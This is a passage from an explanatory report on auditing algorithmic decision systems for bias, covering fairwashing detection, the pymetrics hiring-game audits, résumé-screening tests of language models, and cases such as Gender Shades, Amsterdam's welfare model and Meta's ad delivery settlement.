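If two groups have 1,000 people each and half of each group is selected, the gap in selection rates is zero. The company would want to reverse the 500 rejections in the favoured group and the 500 selections in the other, so N = 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 people, the gap can still grow by (1,000 − 400)/1,000 = 0.6. For example, the auditor might check 200 of those rejections and 200 of those selections. The company can then reverse the remaining 300 of each, which raises the favoured group's selection rate to 80% and lowers the other's to 20%.

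That calculation is generous to the auditor, who checks only decisions that the company would want to reverse. A real auditor doesn't know all the decisions beforehand. In a random sample of 400, about half the checks would fall on decisions the company was happy to leave alone, and the gap could grow by about 0.8. (This fits the random-sampling theorem, which counts changes in both directions. The 400 well-chosen checks would do nothing to stop the company from favouring the other group instead.)

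The checks that best prevent a later change are useless for measuring the gap today. In the example, the auditor would sample 200 rejected people from one group and 200 selected people from the other, making the system look extremely biased when it is not. Verma and colleagues therefore also considered requiring the sample to be realistic. If it must contain equal numbers from each group and show a gap within five points of the true one, the gap's possible growth in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.79.

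The bound also shows that measuring a system differs from restraining its owner. A sample of 400 measures a selection rate about equally well whether the tool assesses two thousand people or two million, but how much it restrains the owner depends on the share of all decisions the auditor has checked. With 10,000 people in each group and half of them selected, the same 400 checks would still let the owner widen the gap by 0.96.

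These figures are worst cases rather than forecasts. The company in the theorem can use any model and doesn't care whether it still picks good applicants. A real employer that rejected most of the qualified people in one group would miss out on good staff, and a change that drastic would probably show up in its workforce.

Verma and colleagues also ran experiments in which the company had to use an ordinary statistical model or a small neural network, and the gap grew by much less than the bound allows. On the reoffending data, a simple model could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. Checking borderline cases worked better than choosing people at random, especially with the neural network. I think the experiments are the better guide to simple scoring tools and the theorem is a warning about large, flexible models, although the experiments covered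 only three small datasets.

### Catching false answers

A company might lie during an audit by giving the auditor fair-looking answers while ordinary users get different ones. Researchers call this fairwashing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with no other source of information can't tell manipulated answers that meet the fairness standard from those of a system that really is fair, however many questions the auditor asks.

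One defence is for the auditor to hold a private set of cases with known outcomes, an approach that Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they are about as accurate as a competent system's should be. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of the known cases wrong. If it gets too many wrong, the auditor concludes that the answers aren't genuine.

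This works only under certain conditions:

- The cases must stay secret. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and genuine.
- The auditor's expectations must be correct, or an honest company will look like a cheat.
- The known outcomes must themselves show a gap between the groups. If they are perfectly even, answers altered to look fair don't move away from what the auditor expects, and the method detects nothing.
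- The task must be easy enough that competent systems make few mistakes. Otherwise the auditor has to tolerate many errors, and false answers can pass as ordinary ones.

The last condition did the most harm in their experiments, which used US census records and photographs of celebrities. Simulated companies could often conceal a gap of 10 to 20 points. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 cases eliminated their ability to do so in only one of the four tests plotted, in which a model judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Almost everyone agrees on what a smile looks like, but there is no agreed list of which job applicants deserved an interview, so hiring is a much less favourable case for an auditor.

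A different defence is to compare the company's answers with a second source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes a two-source audit, in which the auditor queries the channel the company has set up for audits and then checks some of the results against what ordinary users see. The two sources needn't match perfectly. For example, one might record each person's sex and the other only a first name. In the experiments, the researchers guessed sex from French first names and were right 94.2% of the time, so even an honest company would produce some mismatches. The auditor works out how many to expect and suspects manipulation only if there are clearly more.

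In a test on census income data, a simulated company's real model had an impact ratio of 0.24. The company altered its answers until an auditor with one source would have judged the ratio acceptable. The two-source auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons. Using about 340 for comparisons raised the detection rate to 100% but made the estimate of the ratio less precise.

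The company must not control the second source or supply the figure for how many mismatches are normal, because it could set that figure high enough to hide its own manipulation. It also must not recognise an auditor who poses as an ordinary user. The Japanese regulators who searched Meta's ad library would not have met these conditions, because they had only one source and their questions were predictable.

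*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* reports that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok gave them through its official channel and what its public site displayed. Nobody would have noticed these from the official channel alone. The discrepancies don't prove intent, since official data channels also have ordinary faults.

A second source is harder to get when auditing a hiring tool, because no public page lists whom an employer rejected. The applicants are the most obvious source, since they know what the employer told them even if they don't know why. An auditor could ask a random sample of them what they were told and compare their replies with the company's records.

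Ajarra and Basu's method is also reliable when some answers are false, as long as the chance that the company corrupts any given comparison is below one half. Beyond that, false comparisons can outnumber true ones. The guarantee is useful against a company that cheats sparingly, but the auditor can't make the company keep to the limit.

Le Merrer and Tredan explain that when the company also supplies the data, a sample it selects can pass checks of representativeness and still mislead. The auditor should therefore draw the sample.

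### Checking again without warning

Every guarantee about the period after an audit weakens as the company makes new decisions that nobody has checked. The simplest answer is to keep auditing. In the 2025 study of prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call one-time audits inherently limited. They also criticise announcing audits in advance, which gives companies time to prepare.

Repeating a test gives an honest auditor more chances to detect a gap, just as it gives a company more chances to pass by luck. A test with a hundred men and a hundred women has about a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. If an auditor runs five such tests on fresh applicants, at times the company can't predict, the chance that at least one detects the gap is about 83%.

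Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of one, a fair tool has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five tests. Combining the five samples into a single test of 500 men and 500 women keeps the risk at 5% and gives about 89% power, provided the tool didn't change between samples. If the company changed it halfway, separate tests are more likely to show when. To limit false alarms and still notice changes, an auditor can run small checks regularly and follow up a suspicious result with a large sample.

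The auditor must take these samples from real decisions, and the company must not be able to predict which ones. This unpredictability matters less if the auditor draws at random from a complete record of past decisions, because the company has already sent out the rejections. To hide them, it would have to falsify the record, and a sample of applicants could expose that.

Verma and colleagues calculated the worst case for a single audit, but nobody has yet calculated how much repeated checks reduce it. They list repeated audits, monitoring during use and multiple sources as future work. Inside access and cryptographic proof that the tested system is the one in use would also close some of the same gaps. New York's law requires neither unannounced checks nor a second source.

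## Can an honest audit miss discrimination?

An auditor can miss discrimination even when the company cooperates and nobody doctors the data. The clearest example is pymetrics, which screens job applicants by having them play online games. Researchers from Northeastern University audited its software in 2020 and passed it, and the company's own published results looked fair. In May 2026 another team published an analysis of four years of real applications and found that Black applicants were at a disadvantage for about one position in ten. All these findings can be correct, because the researchers and the company asked different questions.

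### The audit that pymetrics passed

An employer that hires pymetrics gets at least 50 current employees in a role to play games that are supposed to reveal traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish those employees from other people in its database by how they play, and the model then recommends applicants who play like the employees. The model is not given an applicant's name, race or sex.

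Before using a model, pymetrics tests it on a reference group of past players who gave their race and sex. The group usually has more than 10,000 people, with each racial group equally represented. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company says, it retrains the model or abandons it. In 2021 Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reported on whether the software really enforced this test. They asked five questions:

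- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to both sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client trick the software into approving a biased model?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release one?
- Did the way pymetrics cleaned its data distort the test?

The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models didn't use race or sex. They also simulated a dishonest client by feeding the software manipulated employee data. Such a client might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 people. In every attempt, the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model it would approve.

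The safeguards were weaker against pymetrics' own staff, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a biased model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. The auditors also noticed that the amount of missing game data differed between racial groups, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the median player's result. When they filled the gaps in other ways, the model they were testing still passed.

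The auditors' precautions included taking payment in advance and publishing the contract and the budget. The company, pymetrics, had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it in public. But pymetrics supplied everything they examined. It chose five of the seven models itself, at random, and provided full data for only one. The auditors assumed that this material was genuine, and watched an employee build and launch a model to check that the process matched.

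The audit was also narrow, partly by agreement with the company. The auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine combined groups such as Black women, judge whether the games measured anything useful, or check models already in use. Within those limits, they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit".

### Four years of real applications

Researchers at pymetrics had also published results for real applicants, and found no gap large enough to invite legal scrutiny. But they reported only aggregate figures, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Bommasani and Bana's team obtained far more data from pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the team to remove confidential information but could not block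 publication.

When all the applications were pooled, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8. A second analysis tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. A position counted as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
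|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

Initially, 136 of the 772 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Because so many tests produce some false alarms, Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That left 82 positions, of which about four may be false alarms.

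Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, nearly 40,000 in total. That share may be high partly because gaps are easier to detect in larger samples. If the models had recommended Black applicants at these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have advanced. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, about 29,300, because many more of them applied.

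Only 40% of applicants gave their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the people affected, since some affected applicants are missing from the data and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They are probably right about the total. An undercount is less certain for any particular position, because the applicants who withheld their race could raise or lower its ratio, as they could in New York's audits.

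The results don't show that 82 employers broke the law either. Only 16% of applicants were known to be in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the four-fifths rule wasn't meant for jobs abroad. Even in the United States, adverse impact is only the first step in a legal claim, and the researchers had no data on whether the games were job-related or had an equally good alternative. The study also can't show that employers would have been fairer without the games. Bommasani and colleagues mention an experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies, which found discrimination against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment measured something different, so 7% and 10.6% aren't directly comparable, but human recruiters clearly aren't perfectly fair.

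### How pooling hides a biased position

Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (0.60) | 250 of 500 (0.50) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (0.30) | 250 of 500 (0.50) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 450 of 1,000 (0.45) | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 0.90 |

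The pooled ratio of 0.9 passes easily, although the finance tool selects Black applicants at only three-fifths the rate of White applicants. In the parcel company example, pooling diluted the bias in one job with fair results from another. Here the warehouse tool favours Black applicants, which offsets much of the finance tool's bias in the pooled ratio but doesn't help Black applicants who want finance jobs.

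Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example in *Q&A*, an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (Smith, 2026), and said it was roughly the pattern they had found. The published figures suggest that dilution also mattered. Only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, so severe bias in the opposite direction was rare, and most of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on anyone.

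Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical occupations, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with combined ratios below the threshold, at 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants.

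Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. A tool might select 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 800 White people apply for the warehouse job and 200 for the finance job, it selects 680 of them. If 200 Black people apply for the warehouse job and 800 for the finance job, it selects 320. The pooled selection rate for Black applicants is then 0.47 times the rate for White applicants.

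Testing each position separately avoids both errors but leaves smaller samples. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants known to be Black to test. An auditor could report a result for each position with enough data and a pooled figure for the rest. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the example calculation in New York City's official guidance appears to merge data from different positions and employers, so an honest auditor who follows it can miss the disparities they found.

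### Why the 2020 audit missed it

Pooling explains the company's reassuring results but not the Northeastern audit's, because the auditors looked at individual models. They checked whether each model had to pass the test on the reference group, which differed from the people who later applied for the job.

Suppose a hiring model favours people who play its test games quickly, and past players of every race are about equally fast. The model would pass an audit based on those players. But if the Black applicants for a particular job are older than the White ones, and older people play more slowly, the same model will recommend fewer Black applicants. pymetrics (2023) has compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. The Northeastern team tested the model before it was used, while Bommasani and colleagues examined results from actual use.

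The auditors saw this risk and wrote that they could not directly check whether the reference group resembled future applicants. They relied instead on the company's practice of retesting models on real applicants and withdrawing any that failed, but that retesting was outside the scope of the audit, so they had not examined it.

Seven models were also too few to reliably find an uncommon problem. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact and an auditor examines the real outcomes for seven chosen at random, there is a 46% chance (0.894⁷) that none of the seven will have it.

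The company's own role is harder to judge. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' original report (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), quotes an internal company manual that told staff to repeat the adverse impact test for every combination of position and location. So pymetrics knew that positions should be tested one by one, yet it published aggregate results, which could mean it steered the audit. But it also gave four years of records to researchers it couldn't silence, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. It may also have found some of the 82 positions itself and replaced the models, which the published analysis would not show. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

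### A fair score on a useless test

Neither team could say whether the games identify good employees. The Northeastern auditors, all computer scientists, considered the question beyond their expertise and urged pymetrics to publish the confidential studies it had shown them. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well anyone performed after being hired. An impact ratio doesn't measure a test's validity, which is the extent to which the test predicts what it is supposed to predict.

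An employer that hired by coin toss would pass a bias audit, even though a coin toss can't identify good candidates. It would select people from each group at about the same rate, so its impact ratio would be excellent. Random test scores could make any tool in New York look fair for the same reason.

A tool can also work for one group and not for another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group would do the job well, and the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. If 45 of the selected men are capable but only 25 of the selected women are, a capable man has a 90% chance of selection and a capable woman has a 50% chance. For women, the tool is no better than selecting at random, but the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that by relying on the four-fifths rule, pymetrics may have prioritized legal compliance over this kind of fairness.

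Validity matters most where there is already a gap, because the employer may then need it as a legal defence. There are reasons to doubt that the games are always valid. One pymetrics game measures players' appetite for risk by having them pop balloons. Bana told Smith that caution can mean something different for a person close to poverty than for someone who has never missed a meal. She guesses that some styles of play are proxies for race, and that models trained on a company's existing staff copy that workforce's make-up, which may not be diverse. She stressed that the study had no causal evidence for this.

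To measure a hiring tool's validity properly, an employer has to find out how the applicants the tool would reject perform. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do. This is expensive because the employer must spend time on applicants its software rates poorly, but otherwise the employer learns only about those the software rates highly. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) propose in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that auditors examine the assumptions used to justify a hiring tool. For pymetrics, these would include the assumption that performance in a balloon-popping game is relevant to accountancy.

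### Who and what the audit leaves out

The Northeastern audit covered sex and race separately, and left out combinations of the two because the auditors did not believe that US regulators recognised them as protected groups. The company had wanted to look at these combined groups, but worried that accepting a less accurate model to meet a standard the law didn't require could lead to a legal dispute. Bommasani and colleagues did check combined groups, and found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 26% for all Black applicants. Some of the difference may come from the method, since they compared Black women with the most selected of a larger number of groups.

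Disability is harder to audit. The games include adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia, but neither team reported how disabled applicants fared. Many people don't tell employers about a disability, and the disabilities of those who do vary widely. A single ratio for "disabled applicants" would combine a wheelchair user who plays the games like anyone else with a person whose tremor slows every response. The first person's results could hide the effect on the second, just as results for warehouse jobs can hide those for finance jobs.

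An audit of the score also doesn't cover what recruiters do with it. With an average of 2,404 applications per position, an employer is unlikely to look at people the software hasn't recommended, but still has to choose among those it has recommended. Suppose the software selects women at 0.85 times the men's rate, and recruiters then interview those women at 0.85 times the rate of the selected men. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which fails. Some studies cited by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that employers who follow the software's recommendations find better or less conventional candidates, but another found that human decisions became more discriminatory with an algorithm's advice.

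An employer's audit can't show that the same person is being turned away everywhere. When an applicant plays the games for one company, pymetrics keeps the results and reuses them for applications to other clients over the next 330 days. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than they would be if decisions for different positions were independent, although the 4% represents only about 20 people.

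The rejected applicants may have been weak, and the researchers couldn't measure that. But when pymetrics ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Each employer's impact ratio could show no disparity while people like that kept applying to employers whose models rejected them.

### Language models that pass simple tests

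Some employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read résumés. Researchers can test these models for bias more directly than they can test the games. They give the model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans, and see whether the decision changes. But the test's result can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt.

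Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they gave models simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Differences in interview rates between races or sexes rose to as much as 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In one open model, Mistral Small, the difference rose from 2% to 11%.

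Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. With a description of Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models of the time showed a racial gap of 6–9% when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap vanished when they had to explain their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The gap persisted even after the researchers removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

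Deleting names would not have been enough to prevent bias. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. An auditor who checked only the models' explanations would also have missed bias. In one test, a model changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

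These tests were still simpler than real hiring. They mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, used résumés from information technology, and did not cover age or disability. Karvonen and Marks argue that if realistic details can bring back race and sex bias, which developers have worked hard to remove, less studied biases are probably common too. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

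*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026, giving each about 24,000 pairs of matched candidates. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. All the later models showed either no significant racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. However, the study used a single short prompt that gave only the employer, job title, location and date, and asked for a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in a similarly simple setting, so a model that shows no bias in such a test may still show it in a real recruitment system.

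A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. The small Meta model with the 3-point gap gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs. Most of those differences cancelled out because some favoured the Black name and others the White one. An impact ratio would miss nearly all of this. If the model advanced 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the ratio would be 0.94, even though roughly one candidate in seven would have received a different answer under another name.

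The direction of the bias also changed between versions. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and the 2026 model GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. A vendor can switch versions in an afternoon, but New York requires a new audit only once a year.

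## When have audits changed what an organisation does?

Some audits have led a company or agency to repair or abandon a biased system. After researchers published error rates for face-analysis software, three companies reduced theirs. Another study exposed a flaw in a health-care algorithm, Amsterdam dropped a welfare-fraud model, and Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements. Each organisation faced pressure, such as public comparison with its rivals or a target set by a court settlement. Local Law 144 puts little such pressure on New York's employers.

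### Naming three companies at once

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The products classified about 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly. They misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

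The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
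| Kairos (not in the first audit) | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | not tested | 31.4% |

These figures are out of date, but they are still some of the best evidence that an audit can change a product. All three companies the audit named released new versions within seven months. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well.

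No law required any of this. The pressure on the companies came from publicity, and naming several competitors together probably added to it, since a company that did nothing would have looked worse once its rivals had improved. It also helped that anyone could buy access to the software, so the researchers didn't need permission to test it.

The companies could still choose how to present their progress. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers measured 17%. IBM counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many that were hard to classify.

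The improvement also didn't show that face recognition had improved, because that is a different task. Software that can tell men from women may still confuse two women with each other. In 2019, NIST tests found far more false matches for Asian and African American faces, and African American women often had the highest rate. The New York police say that the software has improved greatly in NIST's tests since then, but *Gender Shades* isn't evidence of that, because it didn't measure matching.

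### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the software correctly predicts that the system will spend $8,000 on the White patient next year and $6,000 on the Black patient. If a hospital offers help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000, only the White patient gets it.

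Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software singled out for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately might well have passed it. The researchers found the flaw because they could compare the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. The auditors of pymetrics had no such access to real outcomes when they tested its models on past players instead of job applicants.

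The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the measured bias. The repair made the product better at finding sick patients, which is what its customers wanted, so the manufacturer had little reason to resist. But the study describes a trial version and does not follow what hospitals later used, so it is better evidence that a company will help fix a flaw than that patients got more care.

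### Amsterdam tests its own model and stops

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare and sent suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag does real harm. The city gave the model 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality and age, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It also let journalists examine the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published figures for the first version of the model:

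| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. If one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, equalising one of these measures tends to make another less equal. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

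Before going live, the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

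To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where a non-Western applicant's file had needed investigating counted for less, and similar cases with Western applicants counted for more. This nearly closed the gap in wrong flags. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished the magazine's account.

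In the summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications and found that its bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thought the extra flags came from setting the model's threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction.

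Some of the gap could have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more about one time in six. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But the city had put the burden of proof on itself, and de Koning accepted that it could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

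In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The audit changed the outcome because Groot Wassink had the power to end the project and was willing to do so, and because he had figures from live use that contradicted the earlier approvals. He also had a strong political reason to stop it. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a child-benefit scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children, were wrongly accused of fraud. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm.

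It is less clear whether applicants are better off. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias had shown up in the same tests, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Accounts disagree about whether caseworkers also reviewed the applications in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that they didn't, in which case the city stopped the model without knowing whether caseworkers would have treated those applicants more fairly.

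### Meta's numerical targets

When an advertiser chooses an audience on Facebook, Meta's software decides which members see the advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when it delivered housing advertisements. Meta settled at once, denying wrongdoing and paying $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022).

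That is a trivial sum for Meta, but the settlement also made it build a "Variance Reduction System". For each housing advertisement, the system compares each group's share of the views with its share of all the advertising that the chosen audience saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for 50% of the audience's advertising views, but men get 40% of the views of a housing advertisement and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to eliminate the variance.

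Meta and the government then agreed on targets. For example, 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views must have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race. New York's law sets no such standard for hiring tools.

A consultancy, Guidehouse, checks the results. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, though the government had to consent. Every four months, Meta sends it totals for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance. In one period, Guidehouse confirmed that 81.3% of advertisements had met the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1% for advertisements with at least 300 views. But it had no detailed records behind the totals and created a synthetic dataset to test the calculations. These reviews can catch arithmetic errors but would probably miss false totals. For its first report, Guidehouse also relied on Meta's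 account of how the government had agreed to certain settings.

Better evidence comes from *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers Meta did not pay. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the correct mix from the advertisements that ran with the system on, which makes the system look more effective. Even so, the change was large. The share of a hair-product advertisement's views that went to Black users was 60–65% without the system and 43–44% with it.

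Meta achieved this partly by showing the advertisements to fewer people. On average, the system cut the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the advertiser's cost per person by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less. The settlement does not forbid this, because its targets concern only the balance between groups. The targets also count views instead of people. If Meta showed an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would get half the views.

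Meta could also weaken the targets by choosing which advertisements meet them. It is allowed to miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of advertisements, and it can choose the ones with the most views. Imana and colleagues had no figures for housing, but in a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Their study doesn't show that Meta exempts its biggest customers, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that pass and fail. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for fairness.

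Meta seems to have done much more where its targets were legally binding. It voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it has no binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of the views still went to Black users, not far below the share without the system. However, they tested only one advertisement, on three audiences.

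In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight of Meta's settlement would run through June 27, 2026. The department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports up to the end of 2024. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay anyone to check them. Housing discrimination is still illegal, but outsiders would have to buy test advertisements again to find out whether the system still works.

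### Are these only the successes?

These four successes can't show how often audits work, since the cases are famous because something happened. Most audits that change nothing never become case studies, and in the 2022 survey of auditors, four in five had recommended changes that the client never made. The search for audits in New York is a better guide to what usually happens, because the researchers started with a list of employers rather than a list of good outcomes.

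Past cases can show what made an audit hard to ignore, though there are exceptions. Publicity led Microsoft and IBM to make changes, but when the American Civil Liberties Union published a test of Amazon's face recognition, Amazon defended the product and argued that technology should not be outlawed because some people might abuse it. A company whose customers don't mind the bad results may wait for the attention to pass.

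The other objection is that an organisation can fix the error an auditor measured and carry on with something it shouldn't be doing. Amsterdam is a strong example. In March 2022 the city's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, asked the city to abandon Smart Check. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city went ahead with its tests, which could not have resolved that complaint. If the live figures had shown no disparity between groups, the city would probably still be scoring applicants.

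Fixing the error can also cause harm. To make its software more accurate on a wider range of faces, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. A more accurate face recognition system is also more useful to police who want to track people at a protest.

The objection is much weaker for the health-care algorithm and for housing advertisements, because hardly anyone thinks that hospitals should stop looking for their sickest patients or that landlords should stop advertising. Critics in those cases wanted the same service with less bias. Many critics of face recognition wanted the police to stop using it, and falling error rates did not bring that about. In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality that followed the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

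## What would make an audit harder to game?

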